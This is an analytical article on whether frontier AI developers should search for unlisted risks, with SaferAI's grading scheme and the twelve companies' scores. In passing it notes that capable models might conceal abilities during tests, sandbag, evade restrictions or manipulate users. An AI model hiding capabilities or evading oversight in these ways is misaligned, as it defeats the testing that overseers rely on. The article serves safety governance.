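# Open-ended risk identification as a demand on frontier AI developers

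## What is wrong with a fixed list of AI risks?

Open-ended risk identification means searching for ways an AI model could cause serious harm without deciding beforehand which kinds of harm to look for. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models mostly promise only to test new models for a few catastrophic risks named in their published policies, such as help with building biological weapons. Critics, especially the French non-profit SaferAI, want the companies to commit to looking for risks beyond the list as well, and to explain why they leave risks off it.

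### Frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies give these policies various names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". The general term is frontier safety framework, or framework for short. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. The company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises to have stronger safeguards ready if a model turns out to have it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a threshold for models that could help a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches this threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common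 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that existed then.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each signatory to publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed a few days before the French summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing when SaferAI last checked. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM instead summarised its existing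 governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The Seoul text contains no list of risks. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and kept the choice of risks to themselves. They also affirmed that they would red-team their models (attack them as an adversary would, to find flaws) for "severe and novel threats", but the text has no instructions on how to look for a novel one. The lists are therefore the companies' own work. METR sets them side by side, with CBRN standing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

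| Developer | Risks its framework covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (a model pursuing aims of its own) |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
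| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattack; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Magic | Cyberattack; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
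| Naver | Loss of control; misuse |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as insecure code |

Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, in February 2026.

Risk managers would call each entry a risk domain, a broad kind of harm that a company commits to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of the same twelve companies, found that nine of them monitor between two and four domains. The lists are short partly because every domain needs its own account of how the harm would come about, and then its own threshold, tests and safeguards. That is a lot of work, and a company has an obvious motive to concentrate on the few domains where it expects the worst outcomes. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for choosing domains.

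### What happens to a risk that nobody identified

This section uses three terms from older industries. A hazard is a source of possible harm, considered before anyone has estimated how likely or severe the harm is, such as a model's ability to troubleshoot laboratory work on a pathogen. Risk identification is the stage at which an organisation finds and describes its hazards. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a hazard could lead to harm, sometimes including estimates of probability and severity. One step in a risk model for cybercrime might be that a criminal gang uses a language model to find a software vulnerability.

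Most industries identify risks first, then analyse how likely and how bad each one is, evaluate the result against what they are prepared to accept, and treat whatever exceeds it with safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this sequence from a 2005 review of risk management standards, which also has a planning step at the start and a monitoring step at the end. Each stage works on the output of the stage before. Campos and colleagues want developers to set thresholds for all the risks they identify, but a developer cannot set one for a risk it did not find.

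Suppose a company lists biological weapons and cyberattack as its risks, then trains a model that happens to be extraordinarily good at persuading people over weeks of conversation. For biology, the company has a risk model, which it uses to set a threshold and design a test, and a bad test result leads it to add filters and tighten security. For persuasion, it has no risk model, so it has no threshold and no test that could trigger safeguards. The model could easily pass every test in the framework. The company might still catch the problem some other way, such as through a worried employee or ordinary product testing, but nothing in the framework would ensure that it did. The example is realistic, since manipulation appears on only two of the twelve lists in METR's comparison, those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA.

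### Three different complaints

People who say a company's list is too short may be making any of three complaints, and one can apply to a company without the others.

Critics of a fixed list may mean that it leaves out a known risk. Researchers have published taxonomies of AI risk, including a large repository that combines many earlier ones, so anyone can compare a developer's framework with the literature and see what is missing. Amazon's framework, for example, omits manipulation. If that is a fault, Amazon can fix it by adding manipulation to its list.

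Or they may mean that the company has not explained why the risk is absent. Leaving a risk out can be sensible, and a written reason (an exclusion rationale) lets outsiders judge whether it was. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because, it says, the studies of those risks are methodologically immature. Outsiders may think this a poor reason, but they can dispute it. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

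Those who demand open-ended identification object that companies have no process for finding risks that nobody has listed, and a longer list does not fix this. Google DeepMind has the broadest coverage of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study, but its framework contains no process for discovering further domains. Meta lists only two domains but does better on this point, because it describes periodic workshops and threat-modelling exercises from which it might add "entirely new risk domains". Meta gives few details and does not say how often the exercises happen. Stelling and colleagues also credit the exercises under monitoring after release, not under the search for unknown risks.

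OpenAI used to go further than either. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI provided for a dedicated workstream to identify and add new categories of risk in the first version of its framework, from 2023, and conceded there that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". That commitment is no longer in the framework. But a leading developer once made it voluntarily, so the demand is hard to dismiss as an invention of outsiders.

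All three complaints concern what companies have published. A company may search for new risks without promising to. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but has not committed to the practice in its framework. SaferAI replies that a company can drop a practice it hasn't promised to continue at any time, and outsiders would never know.

### A new domain or a new route

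"Unknown risk" is also ambiguous. It can mean a whole domain that nobody had thought to list, or an unexpected route to a harm already on the list.

Campos and colleagues give an example of a new route to a known harm. Early thinking about AI and biological weapons focused on what a model had learned in training. Developers then built models with long context windows, which let a user put a very large amount of text into a single request. Such a model can become helpful through material in the request, even if its training did not cover that material. The domain and the feared outcome are the same, but the risk model is now wrong, and the developer has to redo the assessment. A test that only measures what the model learned in training would presumably miss the change.

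Finding a new risk domain means adding an entry to the framework, with all the work that involves. Finding a new route to a known risk means revising the risk model and tests for an existing entry, which takes less work and doesn't require the company to admit that its list was incomplete. SaferAI's own emphasis has shifted between the two. Campos and colleagues describe the main purpose of open-ended red teaming as finding risk factors that the earlier modelling missed, which includes new routes. The headline finding of Stelling and colleagues is about "novel risk domains", though their explanation also mentions new vectors. A developer could reasonably accept the case for looking for new routes and remain unconvinced that there are many new domains left to find.

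### SaferAI and its ratings

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management on 2 October 2024. He told TIME that he wanted the ratings to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). SaferAI rated six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2 and xAI last with 0, according to an excerpt from the TIME article.

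Open-ended identification was a secondary point at that stage. In its account of the first ratings, SaferAI listed three things missing from the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: a systematic process for identifying risks, a defined risk tolerance (the most risk a company will accept) and any numerical assessment of risk. SaferAI called risk tolerance and analysis the most important part and spent most of the account on them, but it already asked developers to use open-ended red teaming to uncover new threats.

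Campos and colleagues set out the full version of the demand in a February 2025 paper, in time for the French summit. They divide risk identification into three tasks. Developers should work through the known risks in the literature and justify any they exclude. They should have their own staff and outsiders explore their models for unforeseen risks, without limiting the search to predefined categories. They should then build risk models of what they find.

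SaferAI then turned the paper into a marking scheme and applied it to all twelve published frameworks. The resulting study (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026) found three elements consistently weak across the industry, the first being the search for unknown risks. No company got more than a tenth of the marks available for it. SaferAI is not a disinterested party, because it both wrote the standard and did the marking. It also helped G42 write one of the frameworks it graded, as it discloses.

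### Why not learn from accidents?

One reply to SaferAI is that no industry began with a complete list of its hazards. Investigators worked out why aircraft crashed, and later aircraft were safer. An AI developer could likewise start with the three or four worst risks it can think of and add to the list with experience.

Stelling and colleagues think a fixed list of risks is inadequate for frontier AI, for several reasons. Some possible harms, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to apply the lessons afterward. Capabilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, so a dangerous ability may appear before anyone has built a safeguard against it. A capable model might conceal its abilities during testing or get around restrictions on its use. Competition also gives every company a motive to put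 speed before safety.

These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Irreversible harm is a strong reason to act before an accident, but it would equally justify spending the entire safety budget on the risk of biological weapons, which is already on most of the lists. It justifies searching beyond the lists only if one also believes that they omit some grave risks. The unpredictability of capabilities supports that belief, because developers can't write a threshold for an ability nobody foresaw. How often such abilities appear, and whether their effects are catastrophic or merely embarrassing, are empirical questions that the argument can't settle.

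The point about concealment is also a problem for SaferAI's own remedy. If a model can hide an ability from a test designed to detect it, it can presumably hide that ability from a red team that does not know what to look for. This weakens the case for relying only on exploration of the finished model, but not the case for working from a description of the system to identify what could go wrong, as engineers in other industries do before there is anything to test.

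## What would a developer have to document?

Stelling and colleagues based their checklist on the procedure Campos and colleagues proposed. The checklist's 65 criteria cover all of risk management, and only a few deal with risks missing from a company's list.

### From other people's lists to a risk model

A developer following Campos and colleagues would start from existing lists of risks, such as the AI Risk Repository. It would keep every risk unless scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it would document its reason for dropping each one. Risks that researchers disagree about would therefore stay in, including some of the gravest, such as loss of control.

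Red teams would then look for risks that are in no taxonomy. Campos and colleagues want them to have a systematic method for exploring the system, rather than trying whatever occurs to them. The red teamers also need the right expertise and enough time, resources and access to the model. Campos and colleagues point to the document OpenAI published about GPT-4o in 2024 as a foundation. They also want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress outside testers' findings.

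Red teamers will presumably report many oddities, most of them harmless, so the developer needs a way to sort them. Campos and colleagues suggest several rounds of review, each more thorough than the last, with fishbone diagrams as a tool for the early rounds. Suppose a tester finds that a model can talk a lonely user into sending money to a stranger. The reviewer writes that event at the head of the diagram and attaches possible causes to the spine, grouped under the model's persuasive ability, product features such as memory of past conversations, the user's circumstances, and missing safeguards. The diagram helps the reviewer judge whether the tester found a fluke or something any fraudster could repeat, though it doesn't give a probability.

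If the finding looks serious, the developer builds a risk model. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this by combining two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial event and branches into what could happen next. In the fraud example, a criminal gang opens an account, the developer's monitoring either catches it or doesn't, and the target either pays or doesn't. If monitoring stops nine attempts in ten, and one in fifty of the remaining targets pays, one attempt in 500 succeeds. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its possible causes. An analyst who begins with the victim's empty bank account may realise that the gang could have used a stolen copy of the model, which would bypass the developer's monitoring. The event tree omits that route because it starts with the gang opening an account.

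Campos and colleagues want the developer to record its methods, the experts it consulted and the scenarios it considered. They also want it to keep an up-to-date register of risks. For each risk, the developer would list the person responsible, the estimated danger before and after safeguards, and its plan for dealing with the risk.

### What the graders look for

Stelling and colleagues grade only what a company has put in its framework, so they had to turn the procedure into written evidence that a reader could find there. The table shows their criteria on missing risks and each one's share of the overall score, calculated by multiplying out the weights.

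| What the framework should contain | Criterion | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the main known risks | 1.1.1 | 5% |
| Reasons for leaving known risks out | 1.1.2 | 5% |
| The developer's own search for unknown risks before release | 1.2.1 | 3.5% |
| A search by outsiders before release | 1.2.2 | 1.5% |
| A rule that findings lead to new or revised risk models | 1.3.2.2 | 0.6% |
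| A watch for new risks after release, and a way to act on them | 3.2.4 | 1.25% |

For a chatbot, the main known risks are cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control, including AI systems that do AI research on their own. Graders give a company extra credit for coverage if it splits loss of control into parts, such as self-replication and deception, or cites the literature it chose its risks from. A company with a short list can still do well on coverage if it scores above 50% for its reasons for leaving risks out.

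**Exclusions.** Stelling and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for leaving a risk out, and a company needs only one of them. It can cite academic literature or a scientific consensus. It can rely on its own analysis of the threat, if it is open about that analysis. Or it can name outside experts who endorsed the decision and give their reasons. The 2025 paper was much stricter and accepted only scientific agreement. Relaxing that rule seems sensible, since a company could hardly ever have used it to justify excluding a contested risk. A company earns further credit by saying which unmonitored risks it might add later and exactly what conditions they would have to meet first.

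A company can also earn these marks without giving any reasons if it covers all the main risks and breaks loss of control into components, because it then has no exclusions left to justify. So although Campos and colleagues refer developers to a large repository, SaferAI in effect grades them against its own short, fixed list of about four domains. The graders may not have applied this rule as written. Google DeepMind covers all four domains and has separate thresholds for one component of loss of control, yet it got only 10% for exclusions. Perhaps the graders wanted a finer breakdown.

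A company has to commit to a process "dedicated to identifying unknown risks" and carry it out before releasing a frontier model. It should state how much time, what resources and what access to the model the searchers get, and why that is adequate, as well as what expertise the job requires and why its team has it. It should document the same things for outside searchers. A company that leaves all the searching to outsiders can get at most 30% of the marks for this criterion, whereas on some other criteria strong outside work can make up for weak internal work.

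Stelling and colleagues accept either a search for new domains or a search for new routes to harm within the existing ones. A company could therefore earn full marks with a team that only looks for new ways its model might help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

If a red team or any other test turns up a new risk, the company should build a risk model for it and check whether its existing risk models still hold. Stelling and colleagues give the example of an AI model that shows instrumental reasoning, meaning it works out which intermediate steps, such as gaining access to a system, would serve some further goal. Such a discovery would probably affect several risk models. After release, the company should keep looking for new risks through a structured process, explain why it expects the process to find any, and update its risk models with what it finds.

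One safeguard seems to have weakened between versions of these criteria. A score sheet on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, appears to use an earlier version. About a third of its marks for outside searchers depend on the company's promise not to interfere with their findings. Stelling and colleagues have a similar criterion elsewhere in their checklist, but it covers only reports on a company's predefined risk indicators and safeguards. On that wording, a company could score full marks without promising not to interfere with an outside team's findings about unknown risks, which are the findings it would have most reason to play down.

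### The scale and the weights

Graders give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. It gets 25% for some sign of thought with little detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. Comprehensive treatment gets 90% and exemplary treatment gets 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Stelling and colleagues had two further researchers review all the scores, but they concede that reasonable graders could still disagree about the boundary between 25% and 50%.

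Amazon's framework scored 10% for describing a network of internal and external red teamers who are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". The graders took this as a sign that Amazon knows red teamers can discover things, but it isn't a promise to look for new risks. They said Amazon could score higher by committing explicitly to a process for finding new domains or new routes to harm, and by describing the team's methods and expertise.

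The scores then go through several layers of weighting. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the overall score, as do analysis, treatment and governance. Within identification, known risks carry 40%, unknown risks 20% and risk modelling 40%. OpenAI scored 63%, 0% and 18% on these, which gives

0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 25.2 + 0 + 7.2 = 32.4

or 32% in the published table. Full marks on unknown risks would add 20 points and bring OpenAI to about 52% for identification. Since identification is a quarter of the total, OpenAI's overall score would rise by 5 points, from 33% to about 38%. The inputs are rounded figures, so the decimals mean nothing.

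Five points would be a big improvement for most companies, since the median company scores only 18% overall, though it may seem a small amount for something that Stelling and colleagues count among the industry's three consistent weaknesses. A company that covers the four standard domains in enough detail can, on the printed wording, get full marks for both coverage and exclusions, which together are worth 10 points. A company that cares mainly about its grade would therefore do better to lengthen its list of risks than to start searching for risks beyond it.

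SaferAI based the weights on its judgement of what matters, and readers may well disagree with them. If known risks, unknown risks and risk modelling counted equally, OpenAI's identification score would drop from 32% to 27%.

### What a good passage might look like

A company could meet most of these criteria in a page. SaferAI prescribes no team sizes or deadlines, so the figures in this sketch are arbitrary:

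> Before we release a frontier model, six of our staff will spend four weeks looking in any field, including those outside our current risk domains, for ways it could cause severe harm that none of our risk models describe. They will have both the final model and a version that we have not trained to refuse requests, along with the tools we plan to ship. At least two will come from outside computer science, and we will publish the fields of expertise of all six. They will first go through a written description of the model, its tools and its likely users, noting what could go wrong with each part. They will then test the model freely and log what they try. If they find a new route to severe harm in the last week, we will extend the search by a week. We consider four weeks adequate because the team made its last such discovery on our previous model in week two. An outside organisation will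 choose a second team of six, with the same access and time. That team may publish its findings without our approval, leaving out details that would help an attacker. We will write a risk model for every finding that could lead to severe harm, check whether it changes our existing risk models, and revise our thresholds and tests before release. If we decide not to add a new risk domain, we will publish our reasons and say what evidence would change our minds. After release, our own team will check incident reports and a sample of usage logs every three months for harms that our risk models do not describe.

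A grader could find nearly everything on the checklist here: a dedicated search before release, the time and access the searchers get, an argument that four weeks is enough, a second search by outsiders, and a rule about what happens to the findings. The weakest part is expertise, because the company promises to publish its team's fields but doesn't explain why they are the right ones. A grade of 75% therefore seems more likely than 90%. A company that went from zero to 75% on every criterion about searching for new risks, acting on them and watching for them after release would gain about 5 points overall.

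The work would not be enormous. Twelve people working for four weeks is 48 person-weeks, or roughly one person's working year, for each model. If the company had to hold back a release until the search was over, the delay could well cost it more than the salaries.

### What the criteria leave open

The checklist doesn't specify how much searching is enough. A company has to argue that its effort is adequate, but a grader has nothing to compare that argument with. For known risks, such as a model's hacking ability, Stelling and colleagues ask whether the company tried as hard to draw out the ability as a real attacker would, which at least gives a rough standard of effort. A team looking for unknown risks has no particular attacker to match. The stopping rule in the sketch is one substitute, but a bad team also stops finding things, probably sooner than a good one. Stelling and colleagues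 acknowledge the general problem that they can check whether a company has described a process but not whether the process works.

Expertise raises a similar difficulty. A developer can easily name who should look for biological risks, but it can't know which specialist would recognise a risk that nobody has identified yet. Amazon's red teamers have expertise in risks related to its "critical capabilities", which are already on its list, so they may be excellent at finding new routes to those harms but miss other kinds. A company could recruit people from many fields, as in the sketch, but the checklist has no standard for judging the mix.

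It is also unclear whether a developer would get credit for methods other than red teaming. SaferAI's heading for this group of criteria is "Identification of Unknown Risks (Open-ended red teaming)", but engineers in other industries have ways to look for hazards without attacking anything. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a group works through a design part by part with a set of fixed prompts.

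The wording leaves unclear whether a developer could use a method other than red teaming. The main requirement is for a "process" and specifies no method. Stelling and colleagues also note that companies describe no alternative processes for finding novel risks, which suggests that the graders would have accepted one. But the details that a company must supply are about its "open-ended red team". A HAZOP might instead earn credit as risk modelling, where the graders want a systematic search for possible routes to harm and mention event trees and fault trees. Meta's threat-modelling exercises helped it get the highest risk-modelling score of the twelve companies and earned credit under monitoring after release, but Meta got 0% for the search for unknown risks. A developer that ran excellent design workshops but no red team could likewise get no credit for them in that category.

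The choice of method also affects when the search can happen. Campos and colleagues advise developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run, partly because safeguards take a long time to build and partly because companies nearing a release date are under commercial pressure to compromise on safety. Red teaming requires a model to test, so they schedule it during training and before release. The search for unknown risks then happens when, by their argument, the company has the most reason to avoid finding one. A group working from a description of the planned system could start months earlier, leaving time to build safeguards for the risks it finds. It would miss risks that only appear when someone uses the model, so red teaming would still be necessary.

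## How did twelve developers score?

No developer scored more than 10% for searching for unknown risks before release, and nine of the twelve scored 0%. Some did better on related criteria. OpenAI scored 50% for explaining why it leaves risks out, and Meta scored 75% for watching for new risks after release.

Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages of frameworks and gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. They published each score with the passages they relied on, their reasoning and advice on how to improve. They ignored research papers and model cards (the reports that developers publish about individual models).

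| Developer | Risk identification overall | Reasons for leaving risks out | Search for unknown risks before release | Watch for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 26% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Meta | 23% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| G42 | 17% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
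| Magic | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

Known risks and risk modelling make up 80% of the identification score. OpenAI therefore ranks first despite scoring zero for unknown risks, while Amazon, which scores highest for unknown risks, ranks ninth.

Stelling and colleagues class five of the companies as leaders in model capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. All five got 0% for searching before release. The study also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice in the industry on every criterion. That company would get 75% for governance, partly by copying G42's risk committee and OpenAI's board oversight, but only 10% for unknown risks, because no company does much in that area.

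### What was worth 10%

Amazon got its 10% for the passage about its network of red teamers. The passage mentions both employees and outsiders, so the graders gave 10% for the company's own search for risks and 10% for a search by outsiders. G42 also suggested that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". Both got 10% for their own search and nothing for a search by outsiders. A company's own search counts for 70% of the score, so each got 7% overall.

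None of the three companies says it intends to look for unidentified risks. Amazon writes that its red teamers help it choose safeguards, but not that it revises its risk models when they discover a new risk, so it scored 0% for acting on red-team findings.

The other nine got 0% because the graders saw no intention to discover new kinds of risk or new routes to harm. For Anthropic, they reported finding no relevant passage at all, which seems harsh. Under version 2.2, Anthropic must meet several conditions before concluding that a comprehensively tested model is unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. It must make a "compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models (its term for risk models). It must also argue that "there does not exist a threat model that we are not evaluating" that carries substantial risk.

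Anthropic probably could not make that case honestly without looking for routes to harm that it had missed, and a search for new routes counts under the criterion on unknown risks. The graders quoted the passage under risk modelling instead, where they took it as a sign of a sincere attempt to cover every possibility and gave Anthropic 25% for its use of risk models.

Anthropic's promise is surely worth as much as the 10% NVIDIA got, apparently for little more than the words "emerging risks". The graders could reply that Anthropic promises a result without saying who will search, how, or for how long. That would be a good reason to refuse Anthropic 50%, but not to refuse it 10%.

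The graders also credited other relevant practices under risk culture rather than unknown risks. NVIDIA got 75% for risk culture, partly because it interviews its engineering teams to pick up early warning signs of risks. xAI got 50%, partly because it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. An engineer who notices something odd about a model could plausibly alert the company to an unlisted risk. The graders could reasonably leave both practices out of the unknown risks score, since neither is a dedicated search before release. But anyone who reads only the unknown risks column will underestimate how much the companies have written about finding new risks.

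### Meta before and after release

Meta's scores of 0% and 75% look contradictory. It earned the 75% for its workshops and threat-modelling exercises. The graders liked its promise to design tests for any new threat scenario the exercises produce. They took marks off because Meta gives little detail and no reason to expect the exercises to find anything. They also thought Meta had set the bar for action too high, because its process starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from end to end. This could miss a model that does half the work for a criminal.

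The criterion for searching before release requires a process dedicated to unknown risks, and the graders found no such process in Meta's framework. But if Meta holds a workshop with outside experts before it releases a model, and uses the results to test that model, it has searched before release.

Stelling and colleagues do have a possible defence. They describe Meta as adding new domains in response to events outside its models, such as changes in the threats it faces. An exercise prompted by what criminals are doing may well miss the surprising abilities that a search before release is supposed to catch, because no criminal has used the model yet.

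The choice of heading costs Meta marks, because searching before release counts for four times as much as searching after it. Meta's 75% adds just under one point to its overall score. Suppose the graders had also given the exercises 50% as an internal search before release. Meta's score for unknown risks would then be

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = 35%

which is more than three times Amazon's. Its identification score would rise by 7 points to 30%, close to OpenAI's 32%, though its overall score would rise by less than 2 points.

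### Reasons for leaving risks out

OpenAI scored highest on exclusions, but with only 50%. Meta scored 10%, even though its framework has the same gap as OpenAI's. Both companies give criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them.

The difference probably lies in how each company treats loss of control, which Meta doesn't mention. OpenAI divides it into long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly in a test). The graders describe these in one place as research categories, and companies get extra credit under the marking scheme for naming risks they may monitor later.

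Anthropic got 25%. It acknowledges the risk of highly persuasive models but says the capability is "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The graders objected that poor understanding is a reason to build a better risk model. This is a fair objection, because otherwise a company could keep a risk off its list by not studying it. Anthropic also gives cyber operations a lower status than its other two domains, partly because the same abilities might help defenders, and the graders wanted more detail on this. They found no reason for leaving out loss of control.

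The graders call Anthropic "particularly weak" at explaining its priorities, but its 25% ties with G42's for the second-highest score of the twelve. G42 probably earned its marks by naming the outside organisations that helped it refine its risk domains, since endorsement by named experts counts under the marking scheme. Cohere got 10% for explicitly rejecting certain risks, but it didn't say what would change its mind. Amazon gave no reasons and scored 0%.

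The graders didn't treat automated AI research consistently. They counted it as loss of control, the fourth main domain, when they credited Google DeepMind with covering all four. Anthropic and Amazon also list it, but the graders said that both omit loss of control. This may have lowered the two companies' marks for coverage, which carries as much weight as exclusions.

Amazon's coverage score also rests partly on a slip. The graders credit Amazon with covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but write in the next sentence that it omits radiological and nuclear risks.

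### Errors in the published results

Stelling and colleagues write in their discussion that eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on unknown risks and the rest scored 10%. Their full table of results instead shows nine companies at 0%, two at 7% and one at 10%.

They also write that only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release or to feeding discoveries back into its risk models. But Cohere scores 50% in the table for having a process to find new risks after release, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Cohere scores 25% on the criterion as a whole because it got 0% for acting on what it finds. They don't explain the 50% in the body of the study, though it is surprising for the company with the lowest overall score.

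The figures for searching after release contain other mismatches:

| | In the text | In the full table |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, process for finding new risks after release | 50% | 75% |
| xAI, process for finding new risks after release | 10% | 25% |
| Companies with 10% or less for the whole criterion | 9 | 7 |

Five companies' overall scores are also one point higher in the full table than in the summary table. The most likely explanation is that the graders revised some scores and didn't update every sentence.

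Most of these errors make little difference. If Meta scored 50% for its process, its score on the whole criterion would drop from 75% to 63%, and its overall score would fall by less than a fifth of a point. The mistake about eight or nine companies doesn't change the finding that no company did well. The statement about Meta is more serious, because the paper's table contradicts it and a reader could easily repeat it as a fact about the industry.

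### Comparison with July 2025

The Future of Life Institute hosts a score sheet from July 2025 that covers five of the companies. It has no named author, but the headings and main weights match SaferAI's. The table shows each score in July 2025 and in the later study.

| Developer | Identification overall | Coverage of known risks | Reasons for leaving risks out | Unknown risks | Risk modelling |
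|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% → 26% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 25% | 0% → 0% | 41% → 29% |
| OpenAI | 27% → 32% | 50% → 75% | 10% → 50% | 3% → 0% | 36% → 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% → 22% | 25% → 75% | 10% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 25% → 13% |
| Meta | 33% → 23% | 25% → 25% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 69% → 41% |
| xAI | 5% → 22% | 25% → 50% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 31% |

According to Stelling and colleagues, only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis, which began before xAI's revision of August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were therefore almost certainly graded on the same text both times. Their scores must have changed because SaferAI altered the criteria, counted different evidence or reconsidered its judgements, not because their frameworks improved or got worse.

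Those changes were large. Meta fell from first place among the five to third, and OpenAI rose from third to first. OpenAI's score for exclusions rose from 10% to 50%, and Meta lost 28 points on risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time so that readers can track companies' progress. They may mean from now on, because readers can't track progress by comparing these two sets of scores.

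The criteria for unknown risks changed between the July sheet and the later study. The July sheet has five, including one for the expertise of a company's own searchers and one for the time and access that outsiders get. OpenAI got 10% on each of those two, which came to 3% for the group. The later study has only two criteria, one for the company's own search and one for search by outsiders, and each starts with a commitment to search. Perhaps the graders stopped giving credit for details of a search that the company hasn't promised. That might also explain the mention of eight companies with 0%, if it dates from a round in which OpenAI still had a few marks.

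xAI's improvement in risk modelling is probably real, since the other four companies all lost marks there. Its newer framework describes in five steps how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues call the leading practice in the industry. Oddly, their table of changes to xAI's framework lists only changes that lowered its scores. Google DeepMind also published a new version between the two rounds, which probably accounts for much of its gain in coverage.

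OpenAI made its most relevant change before either round, when it dropped the workstream for finding new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues say OpenAI would have scored higher on identification if it had kept this commitment.

### What other graders found

In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Risk identification is one of the index's 37 indicators and one of four under the heading of safety frameworks. The experts give one grade per heading and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, so no company has a separate grade for risk identification.

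For safety frameworks as a whole, Anthropic got B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. SaferAI's overall scores follow the same order, except that Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four indicators under this heading have the same names as the four parts of SaferAI's marking scheme, so the two organisations were asking much the same questions.

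In its summary, the Future of Life Institute commends Meta for publishing a framework with more detail on risk identification and threat modelling, and Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to its list of risks. It also wants xAI to extend its tests to AI research. These comments concern which risks the companies list and how well they analyse them. Most of its other advice on frameworks is about measurable thresholds, audits and who has the power to stop a release. None of its main recommendations is for a company to search for unknown risks, so SaferAI's demand is not yet standard, even among graders who think the companies are doing badly.

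Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues, who gave them 20% and 21%, attribute the difference to what each project counts. AI Lab Watch looks at a company's wider safety practices, while SaferAI looks for explicit commitments. Meta makes more of these than Google DeepMind on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something. A company can therefore do a lot of safety work and get a mediocre score from SaferAI, or the reverse.

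### How much weight the scores can bear

The most obvious objection to the scores is that SaferAI doesn't count practices a company follows but hasn't promised to follow. SaferAI used to count anything a company had published, including research papers and model cards. It stopped because large companies publish more than small ones, and because model cards vary in detail even within one company.

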